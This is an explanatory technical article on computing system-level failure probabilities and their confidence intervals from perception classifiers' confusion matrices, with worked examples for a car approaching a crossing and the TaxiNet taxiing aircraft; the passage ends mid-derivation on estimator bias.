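# Confidence intervals for system-level failure probabilities computed from a classifier's confusion matrix

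## What the confusion matrix measures and what a safety claim needs

Autonomous cars, aircraft and robots often navigate by camera. A classifier, usually a neural network, assigns each image one of a few labels, such as "pedestrian at the crossing" or "crossing clear", and a controller brakes or steers according to the label. Engineers test the classifier on images whose true labels they know. But the vehicle's safety depends on the probability that the whole system has an accident during a trip, as it responds to one image after another.

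In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) turned the error rates from a classifier's confusion matrix into a probabilistic model of the vehicle. They then used a program to compute the probability that the vehicle meets a formal safety requirement. The failure probability, which is the chance that a single run of the system violates the requirement, is one minus that number. Because the error rates come from a finite number of test images, the failure probability also has sampling error, and a confidence interval shows how large that error may be.

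### Counts, rates and class balance

A confusion matrix is a table of counts that shows how often inputs with each true state received each predicted state. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian classifier on 1,000 images, half of them with a pedestrian, and gets these invented counts:

| True state | Predicted: pedestrian | Predicted: clear | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 490 | 10 | 500 |
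| Clear | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives the entry rate, which estimates the probability of that prediction given the true state. The classifier misses pedestrians at a rate of 10/500 = 0.02 and raises false alarms at a rate of 40/500 = 0.08. Recall for pedestrians is also an entry rate. It is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier labels correctly, 490/500 = 0.98. Precision, the share of "pedestrian" predictions that are correct, divides by the column total instead, giving 490/530 ≈ 0.92. Accuracy is the share of all images labeled correctly, 950/1,000 = 0.95.

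Precision changes with the mix of images in the test set. If the same classifier, with the same rates within each row, is tested on 50 pedestrians and 950 clear crossings, it detects 49 of the pedestrians and raises 76 false alarms. Recall is still 0.98, but precision falls to 49/125, about 0.39, and accuracy falls to 0.923. A system model uses the rates within each row because they do not depend on this mix. The model already contains the true state at each moment and needs the probability of each label in that state.

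Papers differ in how they define precision and lay out the confusion matrix. Badithela and colleagues compute precision from rates rather than counts, as recall divided by the sum of recall and the false-positive rate. For two classes, this equals the precision on a test set with equal numbers of each, so it does not change with the class balance. They also put the true class in the columns of the matrix, as does Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) puts it in the rows, as in the table above.

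Mixing up the rows and columns of a confusion matrix gives wrong probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a test set of 11,108 images to study TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft pointed to one particular side in 2,101 of the images, and TaxiNet reported a straight heading for 91 of those. The rate of this error is 91/2,101, or about 0.043. A reader who expected the true classes in the columns would divide 91 by the column total of 5,583, get 0.016, and take that as the rate at which TaxiNet reports that side when the heading is straight.

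### Requirements on whole runs

Because a wrong label concerns only one image and an accident unfolds over many, the models describe the system by its state at each time step (for example, its position, its speed and what is at the crossing) and treat a run as a sequence of these states. The specification is a requirement on runs. Engineers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time.

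Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is one such language. "Always", written $\Box$ or G, holds for a run if a condition is true at every step. "Eventually", written $\Diamond$ or F, holds if the condition is true at some step. The formula $p \; U \; q$, "p until q", holds if $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before that. For example, the car stays below walking pace until it has cleared the crossing.

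For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use the LTL formula

$$\Box\,(d > L),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $L$ is 5 metres. In words, the car is more than 5 metres from the obstacle at every step. A single state with $d \le L$ violates the formula, whatever happens afterwards, so the failure probability is the probability of eventually reaching such a state.

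An LTL formula is true or false of one run and contains no probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, adds them. As Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, defines its central operator, a state satisfies $P_J(\varphi)$ if the probability that runs from that state fulfil $\varphi$ lies in the interval $J$. With a suitable $J$, an engineer can require that the probability of a crash is at most one in a thousand. Model-checking software also accepts a query form that returns the probability itself, and Păsăreanu and colleagues use it for the aircraft:

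$$P_{=?}\,[\,F\,(\mathit{cte} = -1)\,].$$

Here $\mathit{cte}$ is the cross-track error, the distance from the centre line. The value −1 marks the error state, in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line and has left the taxiway. The query is for the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches this state.

### Markov chains, choices and model checkers

Such a query needs a model that assigns probabilities to runs. The simplest is a Markov chain, which has a set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the present state. Labels on the states mark the conditions used in the formulas, such as "crash".

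Suppose a car photographs a crossing three times as it approaches, while a pedestrian waits there. The car brakes permanently if the classifier labels any image "pedestrian", but drives on and violates the specification if it labels all three "clear". With the rates from the table, the classifier labels each image "pedestrian" with probability 0.98 and "clear" with probability 0.02, so the probability of failure is $0.02^3 = 0.000008$. This calculation assumes that a miss on one image does not make a miss on the next more likely, which is doubtful for photographs of one scene taken moments apart.

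A model checker is a program that does this calculation for models too large to solve by hand. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes the general technique. The user specifies a property in temporal logic, and an algorithm checks it against a model of the system. The algorithm works from the model's structure instead of simulated runs, so any sampling error in the result comes from the entry rates. Badithela and colleagues used the model checker Storm, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM.

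Some features of a system have no known probability. For example, the car may sometimes approach so fast that it gets only two photographs, and nobody knows how often. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents such a feature as a choice without a probability and assigns probabilities to the rest. PRISM lists an unknown environment as one thing these choices can represent. A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice, and each scheduler gives its own failure probability. For the car, this is 0.000008 with three photographs and $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ with two. The PRISM queries Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the smallest and largest values over all schedulers. A safety claim has to use the largest failure probability, here 0.0004, because the model does not exclude the fast approach.

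### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

The three-photograph car also shows that accuracy does not determine the probability of a system failure. Let A be the classifier in the table, and let B have the two error counts swapped, so that on the same 1,000 images B misses 40 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms. Both have an accuracy of 0.95. The car fails to stop for a waiting pedestrian with probability 0.000008 if it uses A and $0.08^3 = 0.000512$ if it uses B, which is 64 times as high. A single "pedestrian" label is enough to stop the car, so false alarms do not contribute to this failure, which requires three misses in a row.

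Whether A is better than B depends on the specification. A second specification might forbid the car from stopping at a clear crossing, where a needless halt could cause a rear-end collision. Under this specification, the car fails with probability $1 - 0.92^3$, about 0.22, with A and $1 - 0.98^3$, about 0.06, with B. The ranking has reversed, although the classifiers and the controller are unchanged.

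Badithela and colleagues found the same conflict in a more detailed model, in which a car should stop next to a pedestrian on the sidewalk but not for another object or an empty sidewalk. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, as required, but also made unwanted stops more likely when no pedestrian was there. They concluded that neither maximising precision nor maximising recall could satisfy all the requirements.

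The matrices in this experiment give an object and an empty sidewalk the same probability of being falsely labeled "pedestrian". The car still stopped wrongly more often in front of the object, because the controller slows down for an object and speeds up for an empty sidewalk, and at low speed a few false labels are enough to stop the car. Two equal entries in the matrix can therefore carry different risks, and which matters more depends on the controller. A wrong label can even be useful, because a fast car still slows down when the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for an object.

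### A bound that holds with stated confidence

All these calculations treat 0.02 as the true miss rate, but it is only the rate observed in one sample of 500 images. Another 500 might have contained 6 misses or 15. The point estimate, which is the single failure probability computed by treating the entry rates as exact, does not reflect this variation.

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes Neyman's definition, under which a 95% procedure yields intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. Conservative procedures guarantee at least 95%. A standard one, the Clopper–Pearson method, gives an interval from just under 1% to about 3.6% for 10 misses in 500 images.

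The 95% describes the procedure, not this particular pair of numbers. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, it is a common fallacy that a published 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, because the interval either contains it or does not. The 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, provided all the assumptions behind them were correct. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* attributes the difficulty to the definition, in which the true value is fixed and the interval varies with the data, so that nothing random is left once actual numbers replace the formula.

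For a safety claim the upper end matters most. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval falls below the true miss rate in at most 2.5% of test sets. For the three-photograph car, the upper end of about 0.0365 gives a failure probability of $0.0365^3$, just under 0.00005. The team can therefore state that, with a confidence of 97.5%, the failure probability is at most 0.00005. This is a probability statement inside another one:

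$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\big[\,\Pr_{\text{runs}}(\text{violation}) \le \beta\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the test data, the failure probability is at most $\beta$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.025 and $\beta$ is 0.00005. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this form for vision-based systems. Their theorem is stated for the probability that a run is safe.

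$\beta$ and $\delta$ measure different risks. A $\beta$ of 0.00005 allows at most 50 expected failures in a million approaches with a waiting pedestrian. A $\delta$ of 0.025 allows up to a 2.5% chance of collecting a misleading test set; it does not mean that 2.5% of approaches go wrong. If the team collected such a set, the bound may be false for every car that carries the classifier, and the claim does not limit how far the true failure probability lies above $\beta$.

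With the data fixed, lowering $\delta$ raises $\beta$. If the team wants $\delta = 0.001$, the same 10 misses in 500 images give an upper limit of just under 5% for the miss rate, and $\beta$ rises to about 0.00011. To lower both, the team needs more images or a better classifier.

Authors use the letters differently, so their results are easy to misread. Peper and colleagues' theorem has $\alpha$ where the formula above has $\delta$. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021), $\beta$ is the confidence itself, and one example has $\beta = 0.9$ and a satisfaction probability of at least 0.81. In the notation above, this is $\delta = 0.1$ and a bound of 0.19 on the probability of violation, although the inner probability in that work ranges over the model's uncertain parameters, not over runs.

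Many people would rather know how probable it is, given these 500 images, that the miss rate lies in a particular range. A Bayesian credible interval provides that probability. It requires a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each miss rate was before the test. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

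With a uniform prior, which treats all miss rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 10 misses in 500 images give a 95% credible interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%, almost the same as before. This agreement depends on having plenty of data. After 20 images without a miss, the uniform prior puts 95% of the posterior probability below a miss rate of about 13%. Replacing it with a prior worth one earlier miss and 99 correct detections lowers that limit to about 2.5%, a figure that depends mostly on the prior.

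## Building a Markov chain of the whole system from the matrix

The car with three photographs either braked for good or drove on, so one line of arithmetic gave its failure probability. Most controllers instead change speed or direction a little after each label, so the next image is taken from a new position. In 2021, Badithela and colleagues gave a general method for such systems, which combines the confusion matrix, the controller and a model of the vehicle's motion in discrete steps into a Markov chain that a model checker can read.

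### From labels to transitions

A state of the chain is a pair $s = (s_a, x_e)$, where $s_a$ describes the vehicle, for example by its position and speed, and $x_e$ is the true state of the environment, such as "pedestrian". The environment is static, so $x_e$ stays fixed throughout a run and each value of $x_e$ has its own chain. At every step, the classifier returns a label $y$, and the controller acts as if the label were correct, which takes the system to the next state $K(s, y)$.

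Several labels may lead to the same next state. Let $O(s, s')$ be the set of labels that take the system from $s$ to $s'$, and let $\hat p(y \mid x_e)$ be the entry rate for label $y$ when the true state is $x_e$. The transition probability is the sum

$$\Pr(s, s') = \sum_{y \in O(s, s')} \hat p(y \mid x_e).$$

Badithela and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented matrix for three classes. In this matrix, the classifier labels a real pedestrian "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. Suppose the car drives at speed 5, and the controller slows it to 4 if the label is "pedestrian" or "object" but speeds it up to 6 if the label is "empty". When a pedestrian is present, the chain then moves to speed 4 with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15 and to speed 6 with probability 3/15.

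Their Algorithm 1 computes these sums by going through the labels:

1. Set every transition probability to zero.
2. For each state $s$ and each label $y$, find the next state $s' = K(s, y)$.
3. Add $\hat p(y \mid x_e)$ to the probability of the transition from $s$ to $s'$.

Each label leads to exactly one next state and the rates in a row add up to 1, so the probabilities leaving a state also add up to 1. A road of 65 cells and a car with speeds from 0 to 10 give 715 states, so three labels require only 2,145 additions for each value of $x_e$. If the controller acts at random, step 3 adds the rate multiplied by the probability of the controller's choice. An engineer who knows how often each true state occurs can average the results of the separate chains, weighted by those frequencies.

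Proposition 1 in the same paper states that the chain gives the correct satisfaction probability, where "correct" refers to a definition that does not mention the algorithm. Under that definition, a finite path $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ has the probability

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \Pr(s_i, s_{i+1}),$$

and the probability of satisfying the specification is the total probability of the runs that satisfy it. The proof is short. Misclassification is the only source of randomness in the model, so the additions in Algorithm 1 produce exactly the transition probabilities of the definition. The two models therefore have the same paths, and the products along them are equal.

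So the proposition shows that the algorithm's arithmetic is correct. It doesn't show that a real car behaves like the chain, which requires the classifier to have the same error rates in every position the car passes through and each label to be drawn independently of the earlier ones.

### The car and the pedestrian

In the example of Badithela and colleagues, the road has 65 cells, $C_1$ to $C_{65}$, and the sidewalk adjoins $C_{57}$. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing is on the sidewalk. At speed $v$ the car moves $v$ cells per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1. It has to satisfy three requirements, which in slightly rearranged form are

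$$\varphi_1 = \Box\,\big(x_e \neq \mathit{ped} \rightarrow \neg(x_c = C_{56} \wedge v_c = 0)\big),$$

$$\varphi_2 = \Box\,\big(x_e = \mathit{ped} \rightarrow (x_c \in \{C_1, \ldots, C_{55}\} \vee (x_c = C_{56} \wedge v_c = 0))\big),$$

$$\varphi_3 = \Box\,\neg\big(x_c \in \{C_1, \ldots, C_{55}\} \wedge v_c = 0\big),$$

where $x_c$ and $v_c$ are the car's cell and speed. In words, the car must not stop at $C_{56}$ unless there is a pedestrian, must not go past $C_{56}$ or drive through it if there is one, and must never stop earlier.

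Small errors in such formulas matter because the model checker computes the probability of exactly the condition as written. The 2021 paper gives $\varphi_3$ a range that includes $C_{56}$, which would forbid the stop that a pedestrian requires. The group's 2023 paper on the same example corrects this, but it also shortens $\varphi_2$ to a condition on $C_{56}$ alone. A fast car can jump from $C_{54}$ to $C_{58}$ without entering $C_{56}$, so it satisfies the shorter formula, taken literally, and is counted as safe.

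The controller has a separate strategy for each label. For "object", the car slows to speed 1 and keeps moving. For "empty", it accelerates to its maximum speed. For "pedestrian", it follows a strategy that the synthesis program TuLiP derived from the three requirements. This strategy would be correct if every label were right.

One case can be solved by hand. A car starts in $C_1$ at speed 10, which is also its maximum, and a pedestrian is waiting. Since $10 + 9 + \cdots + 1 = 55$, the car can stop in $C_{56}$ only if it brakes at every single step. For the first nine images "pedestrian" and "object" both make it brake. At the tenth image it is down to speed 1, where "object" would keep it rolling, so only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of a correct stop is

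$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895,$$

and the failure probability is about 0.91. (Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, which is ten times too high.) A car with a maximum speed of 1 depends only on the last label before the cell, so by the same reasoning it stops correctly with probability 10/15, or 0.67. The matrix is the same in both cases.

This calculation ends the run when the car has stopped. If the car kept taking photographs and acting on the labels, an "empty" label would eventually start it moving again, and $\varphi_2$ would fail with probability 1. How a run ends is one of the modelling decisions that cannot be read from the matrix.

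Badithela and colleagues computed the satisfaction probability for all combinations of starting speed and maximum speed up to 10. With a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the probability falls as the starting speed rises, apart from a small rise between 9 and 10. A slow car takes many photographs and becomes too fast to stop only after several wrong "empty" labels in a row. Such a series of errors is so rare that, for a starting speed of 1, the probability is practically the same for all maximum speeds from 3 upward.

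When the sidewalk has an object on it or is empty, the car should drive past, and a higher maximum speed makes it more likely to do so. With an object, the satisfaction probability is lowest for the car with maximum speed 1, which can stop in a single step. A single label decides whether this car drives past, and it does so correctly unless that label is a false "pedestrian", so the probability is 13/15, about 0.87.

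The experiments on precision and recall needed a whole matrix for each pair of values, and two numbers do not determine the nine rates for three classes. Badithela and colleagues filled the gaps by convention. With recall $r$ and precision $p$ for pedestrians, they set

$$TP = r, \quad FN = 1 - r, \quad FP = r\left(\tfrac{1}{p} - 1\right), \quad TN = 2 - FP.$$

The experiment's confusion matrix splits the missed pedestrians evenly between "object" and "empty", and gives objects and empty sidewalks the same rate of false "pedestrian" labels, $FP/2$. For $r = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$, that rate is 0.1125. Here $p$ is the precision on a test set with equal numbers of all three classes. The paper defines precision using the average of the other classes' false-label rates, and under that definition the same matrix has a precision of 0.89.

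For a car with maximum speed 5, these matrices gave the conflict described earlier, in which higher recall brings more unwanted stops as well as more required ones. The direction of this result follows from how the controller works, but its size depends partly on the convention for splitting missed pedestrians between "object" and "empty". If more of them went to "object", a fast car would brake more often at the same precision and recall. An engineer with a measured confusion matrix should therefore use all of its entries rather than rebuild it from summary figures.

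### Which labels and which rows

A camera image may show five pedestrians and two parked cars at different distances. The usual matrix for an object detector counts each object separately, with an extra label for objects the detector missed. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) changed both the labels and the rows to fit what the car's planner uses. They revised the paper a year later as *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*.

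Their first change is to use sets of true statements as the matrix's labels: "there is a pedestrian", "there is an object", both, or neither. A planner that stops for one pedestrian also stops for five, so its action is the same if the detector finds only three of the five. This proposition-labelled matrix therefore adds one count per image and distance range, rather than one per object.

The choice of labels also changes what the chain has to assume. If two pedestrians stand at the crossing, the class-labelled chain multiplies two detection rates, which assumes that missing one pedestrian doesn't make the detector more likely to miss the other. The proposition-labelled matrix doesn't need this assumption for a group of pedestrians, because it directly measures how often the detector reports no pedestrian when at least one is present.

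The second change, the distance-parametrised matrix, splits the test data into 10-metre distance ranges and builds a matrix for each. To compute the transitions from a state, the algorithm uses the matrix for the car's distance from the crossing in that state. It otherwise sums the rates as before.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They took the front-camera images from the first 85 scenes, each 20 seconds long with 40 labelled frames, and ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector whose developers had trained it on a different collection. The counts for objects within 10 metres, in the 2023 version and with true states in rows, were:

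| True class | Detected as pedestrian | Detected as object | Not detected | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 31 | 0 | 121 | 152 |
| Object | 0 | 165 | 665 | 830 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 2,722 | 2,722 |

The detector found only 31 of the 152 pedestrians in the nearest distance range, or 20%. The 2022 version lists 158 pedestrians for the same 31 detections, so the choice of which objects to include can change a rate even without sampling error. With proposition labels, the detector correctly reported "pedestrian" for 22 of the 81 images that had pedestrians but no other objects in this range, or 27%.

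The probability of meeting the requirements was also low, about 20% for a car with maximum speed 1. This is close to the detection rate in the nearest range, as expected when the last label decides the outcome. Using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the satisfaction probability at low speeds, and proposition labels gave higher values than class labels. Badithela and colleagues describe the new matrices as less conservative. Part of the gain comes from better information, since the decisive images are taken at close range. The test is also easier, because the detector no longer has to find every pedestrian, and whether that is fair depends on the planner.

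The thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* tests PointPillars, a detector for lidar, which scans in all directions with a laser. It shows that grouping objects by distance only can make a correct label too easy to get, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car counts even when the detector misses the one in front. The chapter therefore also splits each distance range into patches about as wide as a car (2.5 metres) and checks the propositions in each patch. Within 10 metres, this lowers the share of pedestrian-only groups that get the right label from 373/520 (0.72) to 649/1,004 (0.65). The satisfaction probability for the pedestrian case then lies between the values for class labels and for ungrouped proposition labels.

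The last row of the YOLOv3 table, for empty scenes, has a false-alarm rate of zero by construction, because Badithela and colleagues left out detections that matched no labelled object. In this model, the car therefore never stops at an empty crossing by mistake. The proposition-labelled tables in the thesis chapter list false alarms in empty scenes but a count of zero for empty scenes that the detector recognised as empty, so dividing by the row total would give a false-alarm rate of 100%. The chapter's system results do not use that row, because they cover only a pedestrian and an obstacle. Checking $\varphi_1$ for an empty sidewalk requires collecting and counting images in which nothing is there and the detector reports nothing.

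Finer rows describe the detector more exactly but leave fewer images in each row. The PointPillars counts for scans with pedestrians and no other objects, grouped by distance alone, show how quickly this happens:

| Distance | Scans | Labelled correctly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 520 | 373 | 0.72 |
| 11–20 m | 492 | 363 | 0.74 |
| 21–30 m | 381 | 246 | 0.65 |
| 31–40 m | 401 | 241 | 0.60 |
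| 41–50 m | 0 | – | – |
| Single matrix | 1,794 | 1,223 | 0.68 |

The single matrix does not show the drop from 0.74 to 0.60. The drop is larger for other objects when they are counted one by one. PointPillars finds 90% of them within 10 metres and 62% between 41 and 50 metres, against 76% overall. But the split table contains very few cases of the rarer errors. The detector labelled a scan with only pedestrians as having only other objects 3 times in the nearest range and once in the next. There are no pedestrians between 41 and 50 metres, so the pedestrian row for that range has no rates. To model a car that starts 50 metres from the crossing, the engineer has to take a rate from another row or make one up.

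The number of labels also grows with the number of object kinds. Two kinds give four sets of statements, but five give 32, or 160 rows to fill if there are five distance ranges. It makes sense to separate only the cases that the controller treats differently or in which the detector clearly performs differently.

Badithela and colleagues also asked how good a detector would have to be. For a series of pedestrian detection rates they generated 50 random matrices each and computed the resulting satisfaction probabilities, which came close to 1 only at detection rates above 99%. The thesis chapter goes in the other direction and derives a detection requirement from a system requirement. Suppose the car must satisfy its specification for a pedestrian at distance $d$, between 1 and 10 units, with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$. From sampled matrices, the chapter obtains a straight-line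 lower bound on the satisfaction probability, $1.58\,TP - 0.622$, where $TP$ is the detection rate. Solving for $TP$ gives

$$TP \ge 1.02 - 0.063\,d.$$

At a distance of 1, the detector must find about 96% of pedestrians. At a distance of 10, the system's required probability has fallen to zero, so the bound there looks generous but provides no safety.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

In the TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues built a chain in which the environment can change. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and both change as the aircraft responds to the estimates. An error therefore changes the true state shown in the next image, which determines the row of the confusion matrix that applies.

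The study replaces the camera and the network together by a perception abstraction, a probabilistic map from the true state to the estimated state. The map has to be probabilistic even for a network that always gives the same answer to the same image, because one position of the aircraft produces many different images, depending on light and weather. For a true state $s$ and an estimate $s'$ the abstraction is

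$$\alpha(s, s') = \Pr_{\text{images from } s}[\text{network returns } s'],$$

and the entry rate in row $s$ and column $s'$ estimates it. Its size does not depend on how many parameters the network has. Păsăreanu and colleagues had explored this idea before in DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022). DeepDECS uses the abstraction to synthesise a controller with safety guarantees, whereas the TaxiNet study takes the controller as given and computes how safe it is.

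TaxiNet returns two continuous numbers, the cross-track error in metres and the heading error in degrees. To count errors, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted position into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and heading into three (straight, left and right). They built one confusion matrix for position and one for heading from the 11,108 images. TaxiNet assigned the correct position class in 62% of the images and the correct heading class in 70%. For position, it did best on the centre line, with 3,440 of 4,084 images correct, and worst at the far left, with 101 of 398. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the training data consisted mainly of runs along the centre line.

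The controller chooses one of three actions from the two estimates:

| Estimated position | Heading straight | Heading left | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | go straight | turn right | turn left |
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Right or far right | turn left | go straight | turn left |

If an aircraft pointing straight turns right, it moves one position class to the right and then points right. If it next turns left, it points straight again and stays in its position class. If it goes straight, it drifts one more class to the right. If it turns right again, its heading exceeds 35 degrees and it enters the heading error state. Drifting beyond the far-right class takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The same rules apply in mirror image on the left.

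A constant $N$ limits the length of the run. The counter starts at 1 and the aircraft moves only while the counter is below $N$, so $N = 3$ allows two moves. Even with $N = 30$ and a more complicated version of the model, PRISM evaluated a query in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### Two moves by hand

With $N = 3$ and an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the probability of a heading error is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator. A heading error requires two turns in the same direction. We first consider two right turns.

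At the first image the controller turns right in two situations. Either TaxiNet reports "centre" and "heading left", or it reports "left" together with "straight" or "heading left". The matrix rows for a centred and a straight aircraft give

$$\frac{3440}{4084} \times \frac{2139}{7035} + \frac{40}{4084} \times \frac{4748 + 2139}{7035} \approx 0.2561 + 0.0096 = 0.2657.$$

This is again a sum over all labels that lead to the same next state, except that a label is now a pair. The aircraft is to the right of the centre line and points right. It should turn left. At the second image the same two kinds of report make it turn right again, but now with the rates for an aircraft that is on the right and points right:

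$$\frac{1119}{3304} \times \frac{211}{1972} + \frac{4}{3304} \times \frac{744 + 211}{1972} \approx 0.0362 + 0.0006 = 0.0368.$$

The product of the two sums is 0.00978. Two left turns add only 0.000008, so the probability of a heading error is about 0.0098.

Most of this comes from one sequence of estimates, in which TaxiNet reports "centre" and "heading left" both times:

$$\frac{3440}{4084} \times \frac{2139}{7035} \times \frac{1119}{3304} \times \frac{211}{1972} \approx 0.0093.$$

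The first factor is the rate of correct answers. The aircraft gets into trouble because the network classifies the position correctly but the heading incorrectly, so the controller corrects an error that does not exist.

The calculation also shows which entries matter most to the failure probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that TaxiNet does not confuse the left and right sides of the centre line, and the position matrix has only eight images in which it does. In the heading matrix, however, TaxiNet labelled 211 of the 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right as "heading left", but none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left as "heading right". This difference is the main reason two right turns are over a thousand times as likely as two left turns. An engineer who wants to lower the failure probability should work on those 211 errors first, although the 2,139 false "heading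 left" labels for straight aircraft reduce overall accuracy more.

With three moves instead of two, the same method gives a heading-error probability of about 0.017. The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway from the centre line, and the probability that it does so in three is about 0.009. These are point estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for runs of this length.

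They then added a run-time guard, a test on the network's internal values meant to flag images the network is likely to misread. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. The chain for the guarded system uses matrices built only from images that passed. In these matrices, the rate of "heading left" for an aircraft pointing right drops from 0.107 to 0.048. The probability of a heading error within two moves falls to about 0.0042, less than half the earlier value. Accuracy rises much less, from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading.

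Each of these products is a rate from the position matrix times a rate from the heading matrix. This assumes that, for a given true state, errors in the two estimates are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues adopted the assumption to keep the model simple. It is doubtful because TaxiNet computes both estimates from the same image, and glare or a faded line could distort both estimates.

Even if the rates in both matrices are exact for the states in question, they do not determine how often two reports occur together. For a centred, straight aircraft, TaxiNet could report "centre" and "heading left" together with any probability from 0.146 to 0.304, while multiplying the two rates gives 0.256. For the aircraft on the right that points right, the range is 0 to 0.107 and the product is 0.036. The sequence with the estimated probability of 0.0093 could therefore be impossible, or it could have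 a probability of 0.033, more than three times the estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues mention the remedy of using a single matrix for pairs of position and heading. With five positions and three headings, this matrix would have 15 rows, one for each true state, and 225 entries. Only 398 images are from the far-left position, and they would be split among three rows of 15 entries each.

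## How counting error grows into error in the failure probability

With 225 entries in the matrix, many of its rates are estimated from only a few test images. Small errors in these rates can become large errors in the failure probability.

A detector misses 10 of 200 pedestrians in a test, and the system that uses it fails after three misses in a row. The point estimate of the failure probability is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.024 to 0.090. Because the cube rises with the rate, cubing both ends gives a 95% interval for the failure probability, from about 0.000014 to 0.00073. The upper end is 3.7 times the lower end for the miss rate, but about 50 times the lower end for the failure probability. If the system failed only after five misses in a row, that factor of 50 would be about 700.

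Adding test images does little to reduce the relative error in the estimated miss rate unless they include more misses. For a miss rate $p$ and $n$ images, the relative standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. When $p$ is small, this is close to one over the square root of the number of misses. It is 31% with 10 misses in 200 images and 32% with 10 misses in 20,000 images, even though the second detector's miss rate is a hundred times lower. Cubing the miss rate to get the failure probability roughly triples the relative error in both cases.

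Badithela and colleagues treated the confusion matrix as known and computed only point estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that such estimates come without statistical guarantees and can be far from the true probabilities.

### Zero counts, loops and bias

If a label never occurs in a row of the confusion matrix, its estimated rate in that row is zero, which deletes the corresponding transition from the chain. If every route to failure uses that transition, the model checker returns a failure probability of zero. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 0.01. A test on 200 pedestrians then has a 13% chance of finding no misses ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$), in which case the team would conclude that the system cannot fail.

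The taxiing aircraft's confusion matrix has a zero of this kind, because TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left as "heading right". The chain therefore gives two left turns in a row a probability of 0.000008. But zero errors in 2,101 images are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.0014, the one-sided 95% limit. At that rate the probability would be about 0.00012, fifteen times the estimate. The total heading-error probability would rise by only about 1%, because two right turns in a row are much more likely than two left turns.

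Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the transitions with zero counts when they computed confidence intervals for this system. Including them raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds in the easiest case and made longer runs infeasible. In the one case where they could compare the two intervals, they hardly differed, which fits the 1% above. If the system could violate a specification only through an unobserved error, the same omission would give an interval containing only zero.

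Loops make the estimate unstable in a different way. Suppose a delivery robot waits at a kerb and takes an image every second. With probability $a$ the label makes it drive into traffic, with probability $b$ it makes the robot turn back, and otherwise the robot keeps waiting. The probability that it eventually drives into traffic is

$$a + (1-a-b)\,a + (1-a-b)^2 a + \cdots = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If 3 of 1,000 test images have the first label and 5 the second, the estimate is 3/8, or 0.375. If the counts were 5 and 3 instead, the estimate would be 0.625, although each rate would change by only 0.002. The other 992 images, for which the robot keeps waiting, contain no information about the ratio. The effective sample size is therefore eight, and the exact 95% interval for 3 out of 8 runs from 0.085 to 0.755.

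The point estimate can also be wrong on average. Each entry rate is unbiased, which means that its average over many test sets equals the true rate, but a non-linear function of unbiased rates is usually biased. For the cube of a miss rate,

$$E[\hat p^{\,3}] = p^3 + \frac{3p^2(1-p)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)}{n^2}.$$

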